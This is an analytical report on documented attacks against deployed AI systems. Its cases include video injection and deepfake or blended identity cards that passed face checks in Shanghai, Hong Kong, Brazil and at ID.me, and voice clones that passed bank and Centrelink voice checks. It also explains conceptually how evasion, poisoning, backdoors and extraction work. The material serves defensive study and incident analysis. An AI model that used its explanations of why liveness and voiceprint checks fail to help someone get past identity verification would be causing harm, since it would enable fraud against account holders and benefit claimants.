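# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems in finance, healthcare and government: documented incidents and what they show

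## What counts as an attack on a deployed AI system, and how cases are recorded

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give a wrong answer or to extract something its owner meant to withhold. Banks use AI to check faces when customers open accounts and to score payments for fraud. Hospitals use it to read scans, and public bodies use it to confirm the identity of people claiming benefits or filing tax returns. These systems' answers help decide who gets money, treatment or access, so some people have a reason to cheat them. Adversarial machine learning is the research field that studies how they might do so.

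Attackers rarely face a model on its own. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown and Stanford universities held in July 2022, distinguishes the AI model, meaning the parameters that training produces, from the AI system, which also includes the sensors, preprocessing software, logical rules and hardware. A deployed system is broader still, consisting of a model in real use and the software, staff and procedures around it. An attacker can therefore succeed without attacking the model itself, by defeating the camera, the upload page or the clerk who reviews doubtful cases.

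### One decision and its points of attack

A bank might accept loan applications through a phone app. The applicant provides the input by filling in a form, uploading payslips and looking into the camera. One model compares the face with the photograph on an identity card, a second uses the form to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, and a language model extracts the figures from the payslips. The face and default models each produce a score. The bank's software compares each score with a threshold set by the bank, then accepts the application, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. Staff review only some of the applications, as the last step in the process.

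The attack types enter this chain at different places.

- Evasion happens at the input, after training is over. The applicant changes an entry so that the trained model gives the wrong output and the score lands on the other side of the threshold. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually by calculation, to this end.
- A presentation attack takes place in front of the sensor. The attacker shows the camera or microphone something false, such as a mask, a photograph or a recording. Liveness detection, a check that a living person is present, exists to catch it.
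- Video injection enters between the camera and the model. The attacker feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's picture. It has nothing to do with prompt injection, in spite of the name.
- Prompt injection needs a language model in the chain. Text makes that model follow the attacker's instructions, and the injection is indirect when the text arrives inside a document or page, in this case a payslip.
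- Data poisoning comes before the decision, often long before. The attacker plants false material in the data the model learns from or looks up.
- Model extraction works from the output. The attacker sends many queries, collects the answers and builds a close copy of the model from them.

A backdoor is a variant of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern during training that later triggers an output of their choosing. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by the property they damage. Ordinary poisoning harms availability, because the model becomes too poor to use. Evasion and backdoors harm integrity, because the model works normally except where the attacker wants it to fail. Extraction harms confidentiality, as does membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a given person's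 record was in the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a reference taxonomy, AI 100-2, whose main families for predictive models are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It classes extraction as a privacy attack and covers prompt injection under generative models.

### Small changes, and what the attacker knows

Write *x* for the original input, *f(x)* for the model's score and *t* for the threshold, and suppose the bank refuses whenever the score reaches *t*. Evasion succeeds if the attacker finds an altered input *x′* such that

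*d(x, x′) ≤ ε*, while *f(x) ≥ t* and *f(x′) < t*.

Here *d* measures the distance between the two inputs and *ε* is the largest distance allowed. The original would have led to a refusal, but the nearly identical altered version does not. For a scan, *d* might be the largest change in any single pixel, with *ε* so small that a radiologist sees no difference.

For a loan form, the distance between the original and altered records is a poor guide. A date of birth that is wrong by one digit is very close to the true one but still fails a check against a population register. The attack has to be feasible, meaning that the altered record obeys the rules of real data and changes only fields the attacker controls. A presentation attack has no *ε*, because a mask need not resemble the face behind it. The formula also makes the concept of an attack look more precise than it is. Musser and colleagues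 point out that wearing sunglasses makes face recognition harder too, and that it is difficult to say when such ordinary behaviour becomes an attack.

How an attacker finds *x′* depends on their access to the model. In the white-box case, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including its weights, and can compute a gradient, which is a list of numbers giving how fast the score changes with each input value. The gradient shows which way to change all the pixels at once. In the black-box case, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to send a query, look at the output, adjust the input and try again. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) adds a grey-box case for partial knowledge. An attacker who lacks access can also use transfer, which means computing the altered input on their own model and hoping it works on the target too.

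Research has tended to assume that attackers have generous access to AI systems. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in their own projects. In 4.1% of cases, a third party had the access that white-box evasion requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model itself was not required. A quarter of the respondents left at least one of the access questions blank, so the true shares may be higher. Some 36.5% allowed no outside queries, between 15% and 16% allowed fewer than a hundred, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of eleven published black-box methods needed. These figures don't show how many people exploited the access they had. Most also come from industries outside the scope of this report, as 15.5% of the respondents' companies were in healthcare and 4.8%,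 about thirteen people, in finance and insurance.

### Target or tool, and three grades of evidence

An AI system is the target of an attack when false input gets past the system's own check. In one such case, an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition cost more than $77 million, according to MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. A criminal who clones a director's voice to persuade a payments clerk to make a transfer is using AI as a tool to deceive a person, and no AI system has failed. Press coverage often calls both kinds of case AI fraud, but they need different remedies, since a better liveness check in face recognition would not protect the clerk.

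Cases in which AI was the target also differ in the strength of their evidence. A confirmed incident is a real attack on a deployed system, established by police, a court, the operator or an official body. In a live-system demonstration, researchers or journalists attack a system in real use without criminal intent. A laboratory study is an attack on a model or dataset under test conditions, with no deployed system involved.

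This order reflects closeness to actual crime, not quality of evidence. A good laboratory study can precisely report its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gave the output the attacker wanted, while a court file may describe the method only briefly and vaguely. But laboratory tests usually lack a threshold set by a fraud department and staff who look at odd files, so their success rates do not carry over to a bank. A live demonstration avoids this problem, but only for the system tested and on the day of the test, and it does not show whether criminals do the same thing.

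*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that is stricter in one respect, because it requires harm. It defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It also recommends that reports record the attacker's malicious intent. The definition excludes demonstrations that cause no harm and attacks that a bank stops at the last check. A stopped attack can still be a confirmed incident in the sense above if someone in a position to know vouches for it.

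Without such grades, counts are hard to interpret. Tidjon and Khomh base their analysis on 89 attack scenarios that they call real-world. They list 15 from MITRE's ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the research literature (which add up to 88, not 89). The total includes both crimes and experiments but doesn't show how many there are of each.

### Who keeps the records

ATLAS is MITRE's public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE builds it from observed attacks and from what it calls "realistic demonstrations" by red teams, the security staff or contractors who attack a system with its owner's permission. Its case studies therefore span at least two of the three grades, and a reader has to open each one to see which grade applies. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection of AI failures of every kind, and the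 OECD runs a much larger monitor of the same sort. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines security incidents from earlier reports with new cases in a much smaller set. Bieringer and colleagues compared these collections, using entry counts they date to July 2026.

| Collection | Entries | What it covers | Sources of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | more than 16,600 | ethical failures, security, AI as target, AI as tool | news media, research papers |
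| AI Incident Database | more than 1,500 | the same | news media, research papers |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | the same | news media, research papers |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | ethical failures, security, AI as target | anonymous reports |

The figure for ATLAS is probably out of date. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies from a single project that began in 2024. The table also omits that MITRE accepts submissions, which is how ATLAS received the tax-authority case, and offers protected or anonymised reporting.

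Bieringer and colleagues mark none of the four collections as holding incidents that an outsider could reproduce, and they observe that most databases rely on third-party media articles rather than first-hand reports. An entry is good evidence that somebody published an account, but the account's accuracy depends on the reporter's sources, and two entries may come from the same press release. Musser and colleagues add that efforts such as the AI Incident Database deal mainly with malfunction and misuse, and much less with intentional manipulation. The OECD monitor's 16,600 entries therefore do not measure how many attacks occurred. The project that added the new case studies to ATLAS also added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter helps defenders set priorities, but it does not show how strong the evidence is for a particular case.

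Collections of this kind favour incidents that journalists can see, such as a trial of someone who used a false face to get past a government portal. A loan obtained with a slightly altered application gets no coverage if the bank writes it off as an ordinary bad debt, and the bank may never learn why its model scored the application well. Musser and colleagues explain that spotting some attacks takes knowledge of machine learning that many security teams lack, so organisations may have neither the ability nor the incentive to identify and disclose them. Organisations that do notice an attack have few places to report it. Workshop participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges but faced bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers.

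These reasons probably weigh heavily on banks and hospitals, though they apply elsewhere too. Practitioners who commented on the reporting scheme of Bieringer and colleagues objected that it asked for information they would not want to share outside the company. An exact account of how somebody passed a bank's checks would also help the next attacker. Grosse and colleagues complain that published incidents lack crucial information about the company and the AI application, so nobody can properly study the attackers' motives. Some institutions are willing to help build catalogues of attack techniques, which they can do without saying which techniques have worked against them. Cunningham and Dotter thank JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Lloyds Banking Group and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, among others, for their work on one such catalogue, ATLAS.

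### What practitioners report

Anonymous surveys are the obvious way round this silence, though the early ones measured worry more than experience. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, including five in healthcare, four in government and two banks. Ten said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 had no suitable tools to secure their models (the paper's introduction has 25 out of 28). One security analyst named phishing and malware as the main threat and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

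Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, reported that 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. In their free-text answers, six of the 24 described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as hijacked computing power, and nine wrote nothing usable. Only the remaining five, 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning as such.

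Even those five answers are mixed. Three concerned evasion. One of these was about job seekers gaming a system, and the other two were about image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents themselves doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The other two answers concerned poisoning. The fullest account came from a respondent who said that people employed by a partner company to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the descriptions that the paper quotes mentions a bank, a hospital or a public body.

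The survey predates most companies' use of language models in production, and its sample came through personal contacts and online communities, so it cannot give a rate for any sector. It does show how much the results depend on the wording of the question. The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes an even broader question, whether the respondent has encountered "a security issue related to Machine learning" during a project. A leaked password on a training server would qualify. Breach percentages from companies that sell security products deserve even more suspicion, and should count as unverified unless the vendor discloses the sample, the question and what it counted as a breach.

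The collected cases are consistent with the free-text answers. Many of the 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues assembled in 2024 stem from neglecting established security and privacy practices. For direct attacks on AI, the mitigation the researchers can suggest is access control.

### Cheap methods first

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers subvert AI systems with simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the academic attacks. They reason that attackers want the money behind the system and take the easiest route to it, so a clever perturbation is worth computing only if nothing easier works.

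When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they offered three kinds of evidence. First, they searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. Second, they obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The researchers checked these by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old evasive techniques. Third, they described a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first-placed team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner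 was the last, which suggests that query counts, the usual measure of an attacker's effort in research, leave out the labour involved.

They also described Facebook's spam detection, which passes each event through several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and the system does not return its verdict immediately. An attacker therefore cannot easily tell which layer caught a message or carry out the repeated trial and error that black-box attacks rely on.

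The search of the incident database proves little, given what the database collects. The phishing data contain only pages that left the detector uncertain, so an attack good enough to produce a confident wrong answer would not be among them. An altered input also carries no record of how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues raised the question of proof on a closing slide and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and so adds no independent observation.

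The positive half of the claim, that simple methods are common and often suffice, has stronger support. One respondent to the 2022 Grosse survey had watched users test different comments to learn what triggered a company's spam models, then share what they found. Musser and colleagues note that people have tried to evade spam filters for decades, and mention some evidence of real hackers exploiting weaknesses in deep-learning systems. Participants in their workshop expected attacks to be most common where defeating a model brings clear financial gain or gives a state a strategic advantage.

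## Passing face checks at banks and government portals with false images

Attackers can profit from online face checks by passing one in another person's name, which lets them open an account, borrow money or claim a benefit. They don't need to know how the model works. Fewer customers now visit a branch where a clerk could look at them. *Fraudes na abertura de contas digitais e assinatura biométrica facial* (Varela and Rocha, 2026), a Brazilian law article, cites industry figures that put the digital share of Brazilians' banking transactions at 82% in 2024. Since 2021, police or prosecutors in mainland China, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States have described cases in which false images or forged documents got past an online face check.

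### From identity card to decision

A remote check usually runs in five steps.

1. The applicant photographs an identity document. Software reads the name, number and date of birth, cuts out the portrait and looks for signs of forgery. Some operators also compare the printed details with a register.
2. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video with the phone's camera.
3. Liveness detection examines the selfie. An active test asks for a movement, such as a nod or a blink. A passive test asks for nothing and looks for traces of paper, a screen or a mask.
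4. A face recognition model turns the portrait and the selfie into two lists of numbers and calculates a similarity score from how close the lists are.
5. The operator's software checks the score against its threshold and combines the outcome with the document and liveness results to reach a decision.

The security of the check depends heavily on where the portrait in step 4 comes from. A bank often has no earlier picture of a new customer, so it uses the one on the card the applicant has just uploaded, which means the applicant has supplied both images that the model compares. A government portal may already hold a portrait from a passport or another official record, and can compare the selfie with that.

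Not all operators run every step. Varela and Rocha warn that the phrase "facial biometric signature" can mean anything from a selfie stored in a customer's file to a full procedure with liveness detection, device data and an audit trail. A selfie in a file only shows that somebody supplied a picture. So when a bank says it verified a customer by face, readers can't tell from that alone which attacks its check could have caught.

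### What a low false match rate does and doesn't cover

Vendors and testing bodies describe face recognition by two error rates. Write *s* for the similarity score and *t* for the threshold, and suppose the software declares a match when *s* reaches *t*. (A high score helps the applicant here, whereas a high default score on a loan application hurts them.) Then

*false match rate = P(s ≥ t, given two different people)*

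*false non-match rate = P(s < t, given the same person twice)*

Testers estimate the false match rate by comparing many pairs of photographs of different people and counting how often the score reaches the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but rejects more genuine customers, such as people who have aged since the photograph or are standing in poor light.

If the false match rate is one in 100,000, a thief who presents a stranger's identity card and shows the camera their own face has roughly a one in 100,000 chance of passing. But that rate applies only when the two images show different people. When an attacker makes a false image from the victim's own photograph, the model compares two pictures of the victim and correctly finds them similar. If the copy is good, its chance of matching is close to the real customer's, which is one minus the false *non*-match rate. Even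 a false match rate of one in a billion would make no difference. Raising the threshold doesn't help much either, because it would also reject real customers.

Most of the protection then has to come from liveness detection and the document check. As an invented example, suppose a false video matches the portrait in 95% of attempts and liveness detection misses 10% of such videos. If the two results are independent, 9.5% of attempts succeed, which is 9,500 times the false match rate in the example above. An attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on repeated attempts therefore matter as much as the quality of the model.

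Liveness detection has its own error rates, which are the share of attacks it accepts and the share of living people it rejects. The first rate means little unless the tester specifies the type of attack. A product that catches every printed photograph may still miss a silicone mask, and a test that presents photographs and masks to a camera doesn't measure how well the product detects video that bypasses the camera.

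Photographs that resemble the victim are easy to obtain. For *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* ("Who is selling our face data?"), the Xinhua reporters 颜, 闫 and 陈 (2020) contacted a seller who had 20,000 sets of pictures of people holding their identity cards, priced at half a yuan per set. Other sellers on the same e-commerce platforms offered software for animating still photographs, with instructions.

### Where the false image enters

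A presentation attack comes in at step 2. The simplest example involves an attendance machine at a public body. The Star's *China public servants use face masks to bypass facial recognition* (2025) repeats a local newspaper's report that staff of a neighbourhood committee in Wenzhou, eastern China, allegedly clocked in for colleagues by wearing printed masks of their faces. A resident complained and accused the committee's secretary of leading the group. According to NDTV, surveillance footage from above the machine reportedly showed the practice, but it was unclear how many people took part or how the resident got the footage. The allegation has some video behind it but is unconfirmed. If it is accurate, paper masks got past the machine, which suggests that it had no working liveness detection. The absent colleagues presumably cooperated, so nobody had to steal a photograph.

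Video injection happens between steps 2 and 3, with no mask or screen in front of the camera, so a passive test that looks for mask edges or screen glare has nothing to detect. An active test still offers some protection, but only if the attacker cannot produce the required movement. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an ATLAS case study in which the red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification, used injected face swaps to complete a mobile identity check in a test environment.

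A third method alters the document at step 1 instead of the selfie. The attacker blends their own features into the portrait on the victim's card, uploads the altered card and takes a genuine selfie. The selfie passes liveness detection because it shows a living person, and the similarity score is high because the portrait now contains part of the attacker's face. A stricter threshold helps somewhat here, since a blend resembles each source face less than a plain photograph would, but detecting the altered card is the better remedy.

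### The Shanghai tax invoices

The best-known injection case involved an online platform for the invoices that China's State Taxation Administration uses to track payments and catch tax evasion. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relays the account that prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district gave to a state newspaper. A group bought high-definition photographs and personal data on the black market and made videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the face check, the phone's camera stayed off and the platform received a prepared video instead. After the video passed, the group's shell company could issue false invoices to its clients. Prosecutors charged two people, who had been operating since 2018.

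The platform evidently had an active liveness test, since the fraudsters prepared the movements for it. The test was weak because they could do this in advance. A platform can request only a few head movements, so a video containing all of them will cover most requests.

The sum of money in this case has changed in retelling. According to the South China Morning Post, prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan, or US$76.2 million. MITRE reported this as "losses of over $77 million". AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in another public database of AI failures, describes a scheme in which the two people "fraudulently collect" $77 million. The prosecutors' figure is the closest to the investigation, and it measures the face value of the invoices, not a loss or an income. Sellers of false invoices charge a fee, and the state loses the tax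 that the buyers avoid. Both amounts are normally well below the face value.

*虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a newspaper report on a press conference by the same prosecutors, adds that these were ordinary VAT invoices, which buyers generally use to document expenses, not to reclaim VAT. If companies had deducted all 500 million yuan from profits taxed at China's standard rate of 25%, the state would have lost 125 million yuan, or about $19 million. The true loss is unknown, and there is no good reason to keep putting it at $77 million.

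AVID also files the case under "Adversarial Example", which is misleading because the fraudsters replaced the whole picture and the model worked as intended on the replacement.

袁 also reports that the people who made the face videos had used the same method to help others pass checks in apps for public services, security, payments and consumer purchases. The courts held them liable for infringing citizens' personal information, separately from the invoice fraud. The tax platform was therefore one customer's target among several, but the report gives no count of the others. Prosecutors charged 80 people in 38 cases of personal-information crime from 2019 on, but most of those cases may have nothing to do with faces. Neither newspaper account describes any repair to the tax platform.

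### Hong Kong's lost and stolen identity cards

On 25 August 2023, Hong Kong police announced six arrests in what they called the first local case of fraudsters using face-swapping technology to take out loans, the public broadcaster RTHK reported. The newspaper The Standard gave the overall counts, and Lo's *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate* gave separate counts for the applications that involved face swapping. In 2025, police announced two more cases, in which the false image was on the identity card. Ma's *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* covers the April case, and The Standard covers the later one.

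| Case | False image | Applications | Accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, all loans | face swap in some | 90 for loans | 4 | The Standard |
| August 2023, face swaps only | swapped face in the selfie | at least 20 for loans | 1 | Lo |
| April 2025 | deepfake image on a lost card | 44 for accounts | 30 | Ma |
| Later in 2025 | blended face on a lost card | 23 for accounts | 19 | The Standard |

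The two sets of figures for 2023 can probably be reconciled. The group applied to 20 banks and lenders between September 2022 and July 2023, using identity cards from at least eight people and forged proofs of address and income. Four loans succeeded, totaling HK$200,000. The Standard reports that face swapping worked only once, and Lo puts that loan at HK$70,000. The group therefore seems to have obtained the other three loans, worth HK$130,000 in total, without a successful face swap. Attributing the full HK$200,000 to deepfakes would overstate their share almost threefold. The group also opened 54 bank accounts. If face swapping worked only once, the group must have opened nearly all of them in some other way.

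In the April 2025 case, police arrested eight people who had allegedly put deepfake images onto cards that the owners had reported lost. The accounts were used to launder more than HK$1 million. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told Ma that this worked because the banks "have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces". An electronic check can pass a false name and a false card if they match each other.

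In the later case, described in South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* (2025), group members blended their own features with the portraits on lost cards, then uploaded the altered cards with selfies. Police arrested 22 people. None of the press accounts explains why the group blended the faces, when replacing the portrait with a member's own photograph would have matched the selfie better. One possible reason is that a blend also passes a comparison, by software or staff, with an older picture of the real owner, but this is a guess.

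As in the Shanghai case, the headline figure, here HK$190 million, needs careful reading. The money passed through 18 accounts that belonged to "stooges", people who lend or sell their accounts to criminals, and 15 such account holders were among those arrested. The real owners therefore probably opened at least some of these accounts. The Standard reports much smaller amounts for the 19 accounts that the group opened with altered cards. The group used those accounts to seek roughly HK$220,000 in loans and card credit. Police also tied the accounts to 14 or more frauds, among them telephone and investment scams, whose victims lost HK$1.68 million in all.

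The rise in the table from about 4% in 2023 to 68% and then 83% in 2025 doesn't show that attackers became more successful, because the cases aren't comparable. The 2023 rate is for loan applications, which a lender can refuse because the income looks too low or the payslip looks forged, so many of the 86 refusals may have had nothing to do with faces. Opening an account involves no such credit decision. The 2023 group also opened 54 accounts, but The Standard doesn't say how many it applied for, so its success rate for accounts can't be compared with the later ones. The first case involved 20 banks and lenders, while the last involved seven banks and payment platforms. Police also count what they find after an arrest. Ma's figure covers 44 recorded attempts, and a group whose applications all fail is less likely to appear in police records.

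After the last case, police informed regulators and financial institutions and urged them to strengthen their checks. The press reports do not name the banks or describe any specific repair. The experts whom Ma interviewed wanted banks to verify new customers through a government identity platform. The portrait in step 4 would then be the real owner's official photograph instead of an image supplied by the applicant. A fraudster who had blended their face into a lost card would have to match that photograph, and their chance of passing would be the false match rate for strangers. The platform would do less against someone who injects a video made from the real owner's photograph, as the Shanghai group did to pass a government system.

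### Brazil's gov.br accounts

Brazil's experience also suggests that government-run platforms can be vulnerable. According to the company Brownpipe, the Federal Police launched Operation Face Off on 13 May 2025, and it involved five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. The suspects had allegedly simulated other people's faces to take full control of their gov.br accounts, which citizens use as a single login for federal services.

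The most detailed description is in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, a newspaper column by cybersecurity consultant Souza Júnior (2025), published nine days later. He puts the number of accounts at about 3,000 and lists deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks among the methods. The masks are a presentation attack, but he doesn't specify whether the videos were shown to a camera or injected behind it. He says the group exploited gaps in liveness detection, which gov.br relies on to log people in without a password.

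The group made money in two ways. It claimed forgotten balances from the Central Bank in the names of dead people, and it took out loans in the names of living people through the social security institute's app. Because a dead person cannot pass a genuine liveness test, checking logins against an up-to-date register of deaths would have exposed those made in dead people's names, however good the mask was.

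The figure of 3,000 is the number of accounts the group reached, not the number of thefts, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. The figure comes from an opinion column, although the police operation itself is well documented. Souza Júnior calls for mandatory incident notices and a national response centre for digital identity, and he advises citizens to turn on two-factor authentication and check their login history. He does not describe any change to the face check.

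Brazilian police have also pursued a case involving a private digital bank. O Popular, a newspaper in Goiânia, reported three arrest warrants and three search warrants against people suspected of trying to fool the bank's face recognition for 259 accounts. These are the accounts the suspects allegedly attacked, and the bank's check may have stopped many or all of the attempts.

After a fraud, someone has to establish whether the customer or an impostor was in front of the camera. Varela and Rocha describe banks that answer a customer's complaint by producing the selfie as proof. Courts have refused to accept a selfie alone as conclusive when the bank could not supply logs, an audit trail or the liveness result, or when location data pointed to fraud. An investigator would need the same records to tell an injected video from a real customer, so a bank that kept only the picture can't prove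 its case in court or find out how the attacker got in.

### The wigs and ID.me

The American company ID.me verifies identities for public bodies. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022) listed ten federal agencies among its clients, and California used it to check people who claimed unemployment benefits. Federal prosecutors accused a New Jersey man of passing ID.me's checks with forged driving licences from several states and a large, curly orange wig. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reports that he made at least 78 false claims and that the state granted about 68 of them. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison.

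The $900,000 in the headlines is only what he obtained from California. Frank on Fraud, a fraud analyst's blog, puts his total takings at more than $2.5 million. The benefits agency granted about 87% of the claims, but like the Hong Kong figures, this rate is a poor measure of how well the face check worked, because the agency also had to decide whether each claimant was eligible.

The check probably failed because it accepted a forged licence at step 1, not because face recognition was poor in the way the headlines about the wig suggest. The reports imply that the forged licences showed the same man in the same wigs. If so, the portrait and the selfie matched because they showed the same person, and better similarity scoring would not have helped. Liveness detection would not have caught him either, because he was alive and in front of the camera.

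The operator might also have caught him by comparing each new selfie with all the earlier ones, since the same face kept returning under different names. A low false match rate matters a great deal in such a search, because the number of innocent people flagged grows with the size of the collection. With ten million stored faces and a false match rate of one in 100,000, each search would produce about 100 false matches on average. Staff would have to review them, or the operator would have to set a stricter threshold and accept that the search might miss someone in a good enough disguise.

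According to Frank on Fraud, the investigation began in December 2020, after ID.me had eventually linked all 78 claims to the same man. The claims shared a pattern, which included his cheap wigs. The selfies and licences he had submitted documented his crimes, as did footage of him withdrawing money at cash machines in New York. The Internal Revenue Service dropped ID.me's face recognition in the week the charges became public, but after objections over privacy, not because of this fraud.

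## Passing voice checks in telephone banking and benefits services

Telephone banks and benefits offices check callers by voice so that customers don't have to remember a PIN or answer security questions. As in a remote face check, software compares the caller's voice with a stored sample, and some systems also look for signs that the sound comes from a recording or a machine. Since 2023, journalists have used artificial copies of their own voices to pass such checks at three British banks and an Australian benefits agency. Each journalist also had something else the operator asked for, so how much the tests prove depends on how easily a thief could get it too.

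### From a spoken phrase to a score

Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* describes how customers enrol at Centrelink, the agency's benefits service. The caller enters a customer number and says "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, and a staff member then confirms the caller's identity. Several British banks use the phrase "my voice is my password".

The software cuts the recording into very short slices and measures the sound energy at each frequency in each slice, producing a spectrogram. Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution*, an entry in a government technology catalogue, describes the voiceprint as a mathematical model based on spectrogram analysis. In most current systems, a neural network turns the spectrogram into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it on many speakers so that two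 recordings of one person give similar vectors and recordings of different people do not. Operators prefer to cite a number of "characteristics". Lloyds Bank claims over 100 in *Voice ID*, and the Australian Taxation Office claims up to 120, including pitch and tone, in *Voice authentication* (2021).

On the next call, the software makes a second vector from the new recording. If *u* is the stored vector and *v* the new one, a common measure of their similarity is

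*s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)*

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The score *s* is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In *What is Voice ID?*, the Irish bank AIB calls its version a confidence score. The operator then applies a threshold to the score, with the same trade-off between false matches and rejected customers as in face recognition.

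Some genuine callers fail voice checks, although Services Australia tells customers that they can use their voiceprint with a cold, a changed accent or background noise. The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6199715* concerns a Santander customer who used voice recognition successfully in March 2025 but could not get through in April, apparently because her landline crackled.

### Why a clone can pass

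Voice-cloning software takes a sample of someone's speech and generates speech from any text in that voice. Studies from MIT and Google showed that one minute of audio is enough for a convincing result, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). Developers try to reproduce the features that make a speaker recognisable, and a voiceprint records largely the same features, so a good clone produces a voiceprint close to the customer's own. A low false match rate between strangers offers no protection against this, just as it offers none against a false image made from the victim's photograph.

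A fixed passphrase helps the attacker, who can prepare the audio before calling. Asking for a random phrase would defeat an old recording of the customer, but not a voice clone that can say any phrase. The Australian tax office uses a passphrase in its app, while its contact centre identifies callers from natural conversation, according to Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics improving Australian Taxation Office call center service*. An attacker calling the contact centre would have to keep up a conversation in the cloned voice, which is harder than playing one prepared sentence.

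A separate model detects synthetic speech, and it doesn't need the customer's identity to do so. Its developers train it on genuine recordings and generated speech, and it learns features that separate the two, such as an unnaturally smooth pitch or faint noise from the software that produces the sound. Many of these traces are specific to one generator or one family of generators. If a new generator doesn't leave them, the detector may rate the clone as genuine with high confidence. Its developers can retrain it only once they have samples from the new generator. Telephone lines make detection harder because they carry a limited range of frequencies and compress the sound, which removes some of the traces.

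Detecting a replayed recording is a different task from detecting a cloned voice, because the evidence of replay comes from the loudspeaker and the room. A product may do well at one and badly at the other, so a promise to detect "recordings" doesn't necessarily cover clones.

Nuance, the Microsoft-owned supplier of the Australian system, claimed to detect synthetic voices with 86 to 99% accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. This is the vendor's own figure, and it combines missed clones and false alarms into one number. It would be more informative if Nuance had given separate results for voice generators left out of the training data.

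Even if the range is read generously, as the share of clones that the detector catches, it is wide. Suppose that every clone passes the similarity test and that attempts are independent. An attacker with five attempts would then have about a 53% chance of getting through at least once at the lower figure and a 5% chance at the higher one. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can reuse a clone that fails every time or change it after each failure.

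Operators also have to limit false alarms. If a service took 50,000 voiceprint calls a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine callers, 500 customers a day would have to prove their identity another way. An operator that believes clones are rare will be tempted to make the detector more lenient.

### What the journalists already had

In February 2023, a reporter tested Lloyds Bank's voice check with an AI-generated voice for Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. A Guardian Australia journalist repeated the experiment on Centrelink in March, and the AI Incident Database records the result in *Incident 523*. The BBC's Shari Vahl later tried her own two banks and described the test in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*. All three were demonstrations on live systems.

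| Test | What the tester already had | Speech behind the clone | What the tester reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds Bank (Vice) | date of birth | about five minutes, recorded for the test | balances, recent transactions and transfers |
| Centrelink (AI Incident Database) | customer reference number | four minutes | the self-service account |
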